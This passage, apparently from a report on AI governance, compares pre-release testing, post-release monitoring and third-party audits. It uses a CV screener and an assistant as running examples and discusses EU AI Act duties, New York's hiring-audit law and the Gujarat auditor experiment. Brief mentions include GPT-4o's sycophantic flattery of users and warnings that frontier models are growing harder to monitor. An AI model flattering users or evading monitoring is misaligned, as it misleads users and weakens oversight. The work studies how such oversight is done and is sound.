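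In March 2026, Nigeria's central bank ordered banks and payment companies to install automated systems against money laundering, according to Uduimoh and colleagues. It requires annual audits of the systems once they are in use, but so far hasn't specified what tests they must pass before a bank buys them.

### How much of a drug trial carries over?

Several features of a drug trial would work for testing the assistant. A developer can choose the outcome and the threshold before seeing any results, and compare a new version with the old one instead of judging it alone. Random assignment is easier than in medicine because the developer can give one version to some users and another to the rest. The developer still has to choose the right outcome, and users' approval was the wrong one in the case of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

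Trials with people can also show whether a model's ability helps its users. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let a random half use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Testing only the model would have suggested a large benefit that these physicians didn't get. Much better models have since replaced GPT-4, and physicians may have become better at using them, but only another trial with physicians could show whether the gap has closed.

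The stability of a drug is harder to reproduce. Patients take the same pill after approval that was tested in the trial, whereas the assistant's developer may release several versions before a long trial ends. The Swedish trial enrolled its first participant in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. Makers of generic drugs usually need to show regulators only that the same amount of the active ingredient reaches the blood at about the same speed. No comparable measurement exists for an updated assistant. Two versions can have the same average score and still fail on different rare requests.

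Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses, but people use an AI assistant for almost anything. A developer or regulator could similarly approve an assistant for one use at a time. A hospital might run a trial of the assistant for drafting discharge letters, then permit that use but forbid the assistant to recommend treatments. A claim about one use would be specific enough to test, and the hospital could keep the approved version fixed for a while. This approach would do much less for a public chatbot, because the developer can't control what people ask.

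The CV screener is better suited to a randomized trial, since it has one use and the employer decides when to change it. The employer could randomly send some applicants to the screener and others to its recruiters, then compare how the people hired through each perform after a year. It should also interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom the screener or the recruiters would reject, to learn whether either turns away good applicants.

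Trials with ordinary users are least informative about deliberate misuse, because a developer cannot randomly assign criminals to two versions of the assistant and compare how much fraud each group commits. To assess that risk, the developer still has to rely on testers who try to break the safeguards, and on a judgement about how much harder real attackers will try.

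## Monitoring after release

A release trial covers one version of a system and the tasks that people brought to it at the time. Monitoring continues after release and covers whatever version people are using. A company that monitors a system must decide what to record, which indicator to compute from the records, when to raise an alarm, who investigates it, and who can restrict or withdraw the system.

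### From a record to a decision

For the CV screener, the employer could store each CV with its score, the decision and the version of the model. If applicants also state their sex, the employer can compute the demographic parity gap every month and raise an alarm when it exceeds, say, 5 percentage points. A named member of staff then has a week to find the cause, and could start by running last month's CVs through the previous version. If the gap stays the same, the new version didn't cause it. If it shrinks, a manager can restore the old version or have recruiters read the CVs themselves.

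Monitoring after release depends on records. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit from the first year would have been a poor guide to the last. A monthly indicator could have tracked the change as it happened.

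The same records would have left a monitor with large gaps. Gender was missing from 24 per cent of them. Nobody recorded which candidates the platform's search had left out, which keywords the staff had chosen or why they rejected someone, and the agency didn't systematically collect data on who got the job. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 per cent of Barcelona's labour force, but Galdón-Clavell found none among the candidates. An indicator that only compares groups within the records can't reveal that a group is missing from them, so the agency would have had to compare its candidates with figures for the whole city.

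Developers seldom seem to record fairness either. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that showed some concern for matters such as privacy or fairness. Of the projects' 5,733 calls to software libraries for these purposes, 89.3 per cent concerned privacy and 2.1 per cent concerned fairness. The projects didn't log fairness measures. Counting calls is a crude way to measure effort, and employers may run different software from the projects on GitHub. Still, an employer who hasn't logged decisions for each group can't later reconstruct the gap between groups.

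### Inputs, outputs, effects and incidents

A company can watch what goes into a system, what comes out, what happens to people as a result, and what people report.

| Watched | CV screener | Assistant | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Experience and qualifications in incoming CVs | Share of requests that are hard or concern medicine | Worse decisions on a familiar mix of cases |
| Outputs | Share of men and of women invited | Refusals, flagged answers, emails sent | Whether the outputs were right |
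| Effects on people | How the people hired perform | Money lost, or injuries after bad advice | People the company never hears about again |
| Reported incidents | Applicants' complaints | Reports from users, staff or journalists | Harm that nobody notices or bothers to report |

Monitoring inputs takes the least work of these methods, because nobody has to judge the system's answers. Suppose that 60 per cent of the applicants in the screener's training data had less than five years' experience, 30 per cent had five to 15 years and 10 per cent had more. This month the shares are 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 20 percentage points, so a fifth of this month's applicants would have to move to another band to restore the old mix. To check many features at once, the employer can train a second classifier to tell old CVs from new ones. If it does clearly better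 than chance on CVs left out of its training, the inputs have drifted.

Drift in the inputs may be harmless, but sometimes the company can predict its effect. The assistant in the earlier example exceeded its failure-rate limit once hard tasks made up about 18 per cent of the total. Its developer could set an alarm at 15 per cent to get a warning before that happens. This forecast is accurate only while the failure rates for routine and hard tasks stay as they were in testing.

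The other kind of drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, which is harder to detect. If the employer changes the job so that it needs different skills, the same sorts of people may keep applying and the screener may keep giving them the same scores. Indicators of inputs and outputs will look normal while the screener invites the wrong people. To detect this, the employer needs correct answers to compare with the screener's decisions, and Vadlamani and colleagues point out that these may arrive late or not at all. The employer learns after a year or so how its new staff perform, but it learns nothing about rejected applicants unless it keeps interviewing a few of them at random.

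### The premises that remain

Monitoring mostly removes the need to assume that the system examined is the same as the system in use, because it observes the system in use, with its current parameters, system prompt and tools. An update can make an audit out of date, but the company's monitoring will cover the updated system. The monitor itself must stay the same, though. If another model scores the assistant's conversations, an update to that model may make the scores jump even though the assistant hasn't changed.

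The sampling premise becomes weaker after release. If the employer records every decision, last month's gap is an exact figure for last month's applicants, and only a small inference is needed to apply it to next month's. The assistant's developer gains less, because it can't pay people to judge every conversation and has to rely on a sample or an automated judge.

Monitoring still mostly depends on listing harms in advance, since someone must choose the indicators. Tracking the gap between men and women won't reveal that the screener rejects everyone who took a year off for illness. Vadlamani and colleagues, who want auditing itself to become continuous monitoring, accept that it requires a measurable specification. Complaints are a partial exception, because an applicant can report a harm that nobody had listed. The employer can then add an indicator for it while the system is in use, although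 the first people affected will already have been harmed.

### Checking every day

Suppose that the employer tests every day whether the gap has changed, using a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If nothing has changed and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79, or 79 per cent

False alarms will average one and a half a month, and people who keep investigating them and finding nothing will probably start to ignore them.

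Dividing the 5 per cent by 30, to give a daily false-alarm rate of 0.17 per cent, would solve the problem for only one month. Monitoring has no planned end, and each extension would require a stricter daily test, which is slower to detect a real change. Sequential tests avoid this because their guarantee covers every time someone might look.

One such test works like a bet. Say that the assistant's developer considers a failure rate of 1 per cent acceptable and wants to know if it doubles. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets on a rate of 2 per cent. Each failed task multiplies the gambler's money by 0.02/0.01, which is 2, and each successful task multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1 per cent. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the average multiplier is

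0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

If the failure rate is exactly 1 per cent, the bet is fair, and if it is lower, the gambler loses on average. According to Ville's inequality, someone who starts with £1 and makes only fair or losing bets, without going into debt, has at most a one-in-20 chance of *ever* reaching £20. If the alarm sounds at £20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent over the whole life of the monitor, even if the developer checks after every task. If the failure rate is 2 per cent, the gambler reaches £20 after roughly 800 tasks on average.

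This test is slow to detect deterioration in a system that has worked well for a long time. After 10,000 tasks at a failure rate of 1 per cent, the gambler typically has almost nothing left. If the rate then doubles, the gambler needs nearly 9,000 more tasks to win the money back and reach £20.

Methods for detecting drift therefore often give the gambler a fresh £1 whenever the gambler's money falls below £1. The gambler can then keep trying for ever, so a false alarm will come eventually, but the developer can choose how rare false alarms should be. If the alarm is set at £100,000, each fresh start has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of ending in a false alarm. The average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 100,000 tasks, while the test detects a doubled failure rate after a little under 3,000 tasks.

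### When most alarms are wrong

Counting failures requires a person or another model to judge each task or conversation. When harm is rare, most of the conversations that even an accurate judge flags will be harmless. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and an automated monitor catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. The monitor will flag about 105 harmless conversations for every harmful one it catches.

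| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | About 10,000 | About 10,095 |

Only 95 of the 10,095 alarms (0.94 per cent) are correct. At five minutes each, a person would need about 840 hours to check them all. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag harmless conversations about a hundred times less often, or roughly one in 100,000.

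A second, slower check can reduce false alarms. If it also catches 95 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless conversations remain, so almost half of those flagged are harmful. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but if the first wrongly flags a novelist's murder scene, the second may well do the same.

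The number of alarms is also a poor guide to the amount of harm. If harmful conversations doubled from 100 to 200, the monitor would raise about 10,190 alarms instead of 10,095. The number of false alarms varies by about 100 from one batch of ten million conversations to the next, so the developer could easily miss the increase. To detect it, the developer would have to count the conversations that reviewers confirm are harmful.

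How much a false alarm matters depends on what the alarm triggers. A developer might accept a monitor that interrupts one harmless conversation in 1,000 to ask for clarification. Reporting 10,000 innocent users to the police to catch 95 guilty ones would be indefensible.

Sellers of AI systems don't always account for the rarity of what their systems are meant to detect. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) draws on a decade of evaluations in Africa, Asia and Latin America and describes four recurring patterns, one of which is "AI performance claims that collapse under prevalence analysis". The sepsis model in the Michigan study had an easier task than the monitor above, because about one hospital stay in 15 involved sepsis, but most of its alerts were still false.

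### The duties in EU law

The EU AI Act turns parts of this process into legal duties for providers of high-risk systems. Under *Article 72*, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also write a monitoring plan. The EU's 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a standard plan and instead require it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A hospital supplier and a recruitment firm can therefore choose different indicators, though a careless provider could choose indicators that are unlikely to reveal problems.

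Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. The latest date depends on what happened:

- two days after the provider or the user organisation becomes aware of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law
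- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The national authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing the system from the market.

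The reporting period starts when someone becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors badly may learn of it late and still report on time. The duty also covers only events that lead to the listed kinds of harm, which mostly excludes near misses, much as California's SB 53 does. For AI in medical devices, the duty under Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and device makers report injuries under separate rules.

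For the assistant, the authority would usually be the EU's AI Office, which supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Under the amendments, the office receives serious-incident reports about any of these systems that are high-risk. The amendments also let it inspect premises, demand access to a system, order a company to keep its records and withdraw a system from the market. A national authority that only suspects a breach and asks the office to investigate may wait up to four months to hear whether it will.

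The start date of these duties isn't entirely clear. The amendments postponed the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements, but Articles 72 and 73 belong to a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both articles as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. That reading is open to doubt, since a provider can hardly monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. For hiring tools such as the CV screener, the duties will probably begin in practice on 2 December 2027, when the requirements take effect.

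The Act's exemption for older systems whose design hasn't changed suits monitoring badly, because drift can make an unchanged model worse.

The authorities aren't fully ready either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in the summer of 2026 that several member states had not yet appointed supervisors for some AI systems. The Commission had published draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025, after the Act's deadline, and still hadn't issued the final version.

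Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have separate duties, and the Commission has had a template for their incident reports since November 2025. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described recent events at AI companies as the first test of the EU's powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

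### How much monitoring happens?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, report that companies didn't comply with the EU AI Act's duty to monitor in 77.1 per cent of 480 AI incidents. They started from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms. They kept those from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after release, and removed cases such as scams, impersonation and copyright disputes. They then used software to search the reports for evidence that the company had met each of nine duties under the Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework.

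For Article 72, the software used keywords about monitoring and the database's record of how the incident came to light. The 77.1 per cent figure covers the 370 incidents in which it found no evidence of monitoring. But news reports about a wrongful arrest or a car crash often don't mention whether the manufacturer had a monitoring system. When Mumtaz and colleagues assessed compliance with data protection law, they put 92.2 per cent of the relevant incidents in an "insufficient evidence" category. Most of the 370 arguably belong in such a category too.

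The figure also can't measure legal compliance. The incidents happened in many countries, and nearly all occurred before Article 72 could have applied to anyone. The researchers did not compare the software's classifications with those of legal experts, though they recommend doing so as a next step.

Of the 24 incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring, 87.5 per cent complied at least partly with Article 72, compared with 5.3 per cent of the other 456. This second finding has a similar problem. The measure of compliance included how an incident came to light, which almost guaranteed a large difference. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may directly improve compliance, though they warn that well-run companies may simply be better at both.

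Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits brought 95 per cent of the incidents to light. This figure overstates the failure of internal monitoring, because problems that companies find and fix quietly seldom reach a public database. It still suggests that companies and regulators would miss many serious failures if they relied only on dashboards and gave outsiders no easy way to report problems. In 57.5 per cent of the incidents, the software found signs that someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm and under outside pressure.

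Medicine offers a clearer case, since hospitals keep detailed records of patient outcomes. Hospitals had been using Epic's sepsis model for years before the Michigan researchers published their findings. They already had the necessary outcome data, but no one had computed the indicator and compared it with Epic's claims. Elsewhere, even a one-off check is rare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts when a patient's condition will worsen. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. To their knowledge, the audit they helped publish that year is still the only one of its kind in Latin America to appear in full.

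### What a monitor can't see or undo

Monitoring detects harm after it has begun. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, but by then its flattery had reached users. In the example of the gambler, about 16 tasks fail before the alarm sounds at £20. That may be tolerable if the failures are badly formatted spreadsheets, but not if they are deaths. A developer can limit the damage by releasing a new version to 1 per cent of users first and extending it only if no alarm sounds. This does little against a single catastrophic failure, such as a successful attack on a power grid.

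Repairs are also harder once people depend on a system. Vadlamani and colleagues note that companies have to correct a deployed model quickly, which rules out retraining it from scratch. Until a better model is ready, the company may have to restrict certain uses or return to the previous version, whatever its faults.

Some effects never enter the records. A rejected applicant may find a better job or give up looking, and the employer won't know which. Someone who follows the assistant's bad medical advice may never connect it with a later illness. More data about the assistant's outputs won't show what happened to people afterward, but a developer could learn some of this from surveys or hospital records, with people's consent.

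Privacy also limits what a company should keep. Conversations with the assistant can contain medical histories, business secrets and confessions. Deleting them after a month would protect users, but it would also hide harms that develop slowly. Growing emotional dependence, for example, might be visible only across a year of one person's conversations.

The European Union's amendments let companies process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, in exceptional cases where they can't detect or correct bias in any other way. Companies must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the normal retention period ends, whichever comes first, and may not give other parties access. These privacy protections are sensible, but they make it harder to track a gap between groups over several years or to let an outsider check the employer's figures. The provision permits this use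 of sensitive data but doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

The UK AI Security Institute warned in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so even complete logs may become less informative.

When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run a copy on their own computers, change it and remove its safeguards. The developer can't see the conversations people have with these copies. If it discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old one. A business that offers the model to customers can monitor its own copy, but there may be nobody monitoring a copy on a criminal's computer, so a regulator would have to rely on reports from victims and the police.

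## Audit compared with testing and monitoring as a means of governance

Governments require audits in the hope that companies will behave better. New York City's law on hiring tools has applied to employers since July 2023, but nobody can yet tell whether applicants are better off. The best evidence on whether audits improve companies' behavior comes from another field, the auditing of factory pollution in India.

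### New York's missing reports

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched in the autumn of 2023 for the bias audits and applicant notices that Local Law 144 requires. The students checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

Wright and colleagues argue that a missing report doesn't prove a breach, so the rate of 5 per cent may not mean mass disobedience. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether it does any of these things. If the students found no report, the employer may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, may have put the report where they missed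 it, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

The CV screener falls under the law because applicants who score above its cut-off automatically get an invitation. If a recruiter read each CV and gave the score no more weight than any other criterion, the same screener would need no audit. An outsider could hardly tell which way the employer was using it.

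The published results may also be unrepresentative. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews in which people who work in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that ratio. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

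Selective publication could easily explain the difference. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a bad result. If every employer with a good result publishes it but only one in ten of the others does, the public sees 55 reports, of which 50 (91 per cent) are good. Wright and colleagues can't prove this happened, but employers had a motive. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost much more. The federal government's retreat from disparate-impact rules may weaken this motive, though it also gives employers less reason to improve a bad ratio.

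One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City because of the law. This changed the employer's conduct, but it doesn't show whether the recruiters who took over treated applicants more fairly. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 audit reports. Even with more reports, nobody knows how many employers should have published one or how their applicants fared before.

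### Who checks the employers?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller to the hotline was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

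The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditors' independence and the data they used. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comparison doesn't cover employers that published no audit.

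The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the department may do so. The department's general approach may be changing. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner.

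Complaints suit this law badly in any case, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision, let alone that women's impact ratio was 0.75. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence from other fields and finds that complaints can be a valuable guide for inspectors. Complaints about nursing homes, for example, predicted the results of later inspections. But residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets, so an agency that waits for complaints may neglect the people who most need its help.

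### An experiment on auditors' pay

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all said the system produced unreliable information, even though auditors could lose their licences for false reports and could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

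Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors therefore probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
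| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees | From a central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that the auditors expected | Unannounced, for a random 20 per cent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

An independent team took the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the experiment, another such team visited some plants in the ordinary system without warning their auditors. In that system, 29 per cent of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Under the reformed system, the share of false passes was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80 per cent.

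About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Those plants also risked the harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off, because the regulator reserved them for readings far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones doesn't explain the result. Higher pay alone doesn't explain it either, because doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than before, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped.

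They expected the parts to depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if no measurements were repeated, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if plants chose their own auditors. If each reading has a 20 per cent chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies ten has about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them repeated.

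A version of the Gujarat scheme could work for the CV screener. The city could assign auditors at random, charge employers a standard fee and have a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the results. The recalculation would be more conclusive than in Gujarat, because pollution varies from day to day, whereas a saved copy of the screener should give the same CVs the same scores. To recheck an audit of the assistant, the second auditor would need the same version and tools, and would have to allow for random variation in the assistant's answers.

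Gujarat also had a regulator that acted on bad readings. New York has set no pass mark, so even a truthful audit there might change nothing. More honest auditors also don't help with companies that never hire one, and about 30 per cent of the Gujarat plants filed no audit, with or without the reforms.

### What makes an auditor independent?

Evidence from other fields mostly supports the finding about who chooses and pays the auditor. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite evidence that car owners choose lenient emissions testers and tend not to return to those that fail their cars. Auditors who hope to sell a client other services also tend to be more lenient, though one study found no such effect on expert reports about company takeovers. Raji, Xu and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accrediting body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit.

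Companies can influence auditors without paying them more. Raji, Xu and colleagues describe a review which found that factory inspections by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had missed several major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand. They also describe an audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. HireVue chose the audit's scope, which covered the documentation for a single assessment and included no independent evaluation of the company's data or models.

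Lawmakers often use "independent" in a weaker sense. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allowed a platform to choose and pay its "independent" auditor. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) would class such an auditor as internal, because it has a contract with the company. The auditors it classes as external, such as journalists and academics, choose their own targets. They are freer to criticise but usually struggle to get access, and companies may retaliate against them.

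The Digital Services Act as adopted offers one way around this. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, explain that a public authority can request data from a large platform on behalf of approved researchers, who need no contract with the platform. Terzis and colleagues are less hopeful about the audits the Act requires. They expect established auditing firms to take much of the work, and worry that standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines will gradually weaken the more probing methods that researchers have developed.

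Even good outside audits may not lead to any action. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators and others, and found that consequences such as a recall, a redesign or a new rule were fairly uncommon. Some effects may be too slow or indirect to trace. But academics can't make anyone respond to the findings they publish, and a regulator with the power to require a response may not have the findings it needs.

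### The mandates of 2026

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York already had laws on transparency and incident reports, but neither requires such an audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement begins in January 2028 and applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

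The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the law requires the developer to write, publish and carry out its own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The audit's usefulness will therefore depend largely on how demanding that plan is. A developer can easily keep a vague promise to "consider" a risk, and the auditor learns little about the model by checking that it did.

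The developer also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The penalties may be too small to offset this, since Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderately thorough audit at $1 million or more, about as much as the maximum fine for a first violation. Bad publicity or the loss of a large customer is probably a greater threat to these companies, so the law's rules for publishing audit results also matter.

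California has begun by regulating the auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the measures, describes two laws that work together. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version of the bill would have gone further by creating a state commission to write both minimum standards and more ambitious ones, and to set procedures for suspending auditors, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

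A register could keep out incompetent or dishonest firms. Raji, Xu and colleagues found some form of accreditation in every established scheme they examined in which companies choose and pay their own auditors. But the ban on unregistered audits could hinder the journalists and academics who have uncovered many of the known failures, if the law defines an audit as broadly as many researchers do. As the coalition describes them, neither law requires a developer to commission an audit.

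At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and its auditor might not reach a verdict for a year or more.

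None of these measures is old enough to have produced evidence of its effects. Illinois could collect some by assigning auditors at random to some developers and comparing their findings with those of auditors the other developers chose. However, there are so few developers that only a very large difference would be detectable.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies so that others could verify the slowdown. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information,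 but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Queries to a released model can't show how fast a company is training the next one, but someone who works in the building, attends meetings and talks to engineers might notice a project that never appears in the documents.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk become friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrusted the right to redact. But Chiodo said that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. It is hard to give auditors this access without letting them get to know the staff.

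Evidence from other fields gives some support both for and against close relationships between auditors and the companies they audit. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient with factories they had visited before. Credit-rating teams that dealt directly with their clients were less accurate. But auditors also learn about a company over time, and an evaluator who leaves after three months may have only just worked out how the developer stores its training records. The evidence on forcing companies to change auditors is mixed.

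Evaluators can feel pressure from the hope of being invited back as well as from friendship. METR's researchers were only visitors at OpenAI, yet a wish not to discourage future invitations affected some of their drafting. An embedded evaluator whom the company can't dismiss might feel less of this pressure than a visitor who hopes to return. The terms of appointment may therefore matter more than whether the evaluator works inside the company. A public body or a common fund could appoint and pay the evaluators, individuals could rotate at different times so that the team keeps its knowledge, and a second team that has never met the company's staff could repeat part of the work. It would also help if someone outside the company decided disputes about redaction.

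Staffing may be a tighter limit on auditing. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, since only a counterpart can properly judge the work done in that role. Few such people exist, and AI companies want to hire them too.

### Before harm or after it?

Economists have long studied a similar choice, between setting safety rules in advance and letting victims sue afterward. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than the regulator does, and that it often costs less to administer because courts act only when someone has suffered harm. He argued that regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when its victims are unlikely to sue.

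The problem of payment is easy to see with invented figures. Suppose that a precaution costing $200 million would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It reduces the expected harm by

0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million

so it is worth taking. But if the developer has only $10 billion to lose, the precaution saves it an expected

0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million

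A developer that cares only about its own losses won't take the precaution, but requiring it to pass a test before release could make it do so.

For the CV screener, the larger problem is that victims don't sue. If an unfair rejection costs an applicant $10,000 but only one applicant in 50 wins compensation, the employer expects to pay $200 per unfair rejection, and may find it cheaper to leave the screener as it is. An audit can give applicants evidence they couldn't collect themselves, which is also why an employer may prefer not to publish it. A law that relies on audits to support lawsuits therefore needs to make hiding a bad result more expensive than revealing it, and New York's maximum fine may be too low to do that.

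Shavell was not writing about audits or AI. The two approaches can also work together. It seems sensible to test the assistant before release for disasters that the developer could never pay for, and to rely more on monitoring, complaints and compensation for smaller mistakes. Delaying a release over every badly written email would do more harm than it prevented.

### Rules about tools, results or management

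*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, distinguishes three kinds of requirement a regulator can impose. Technology-based regulation tells companies which equipment or methods to use, performance-based regulation sets a result they must achieve, and management-based regulation makes them study their own risks and plan how to control them. Food safety is a familiar example of management-based regulation, in which a producer must work out where contamination could enter its process and check those points.

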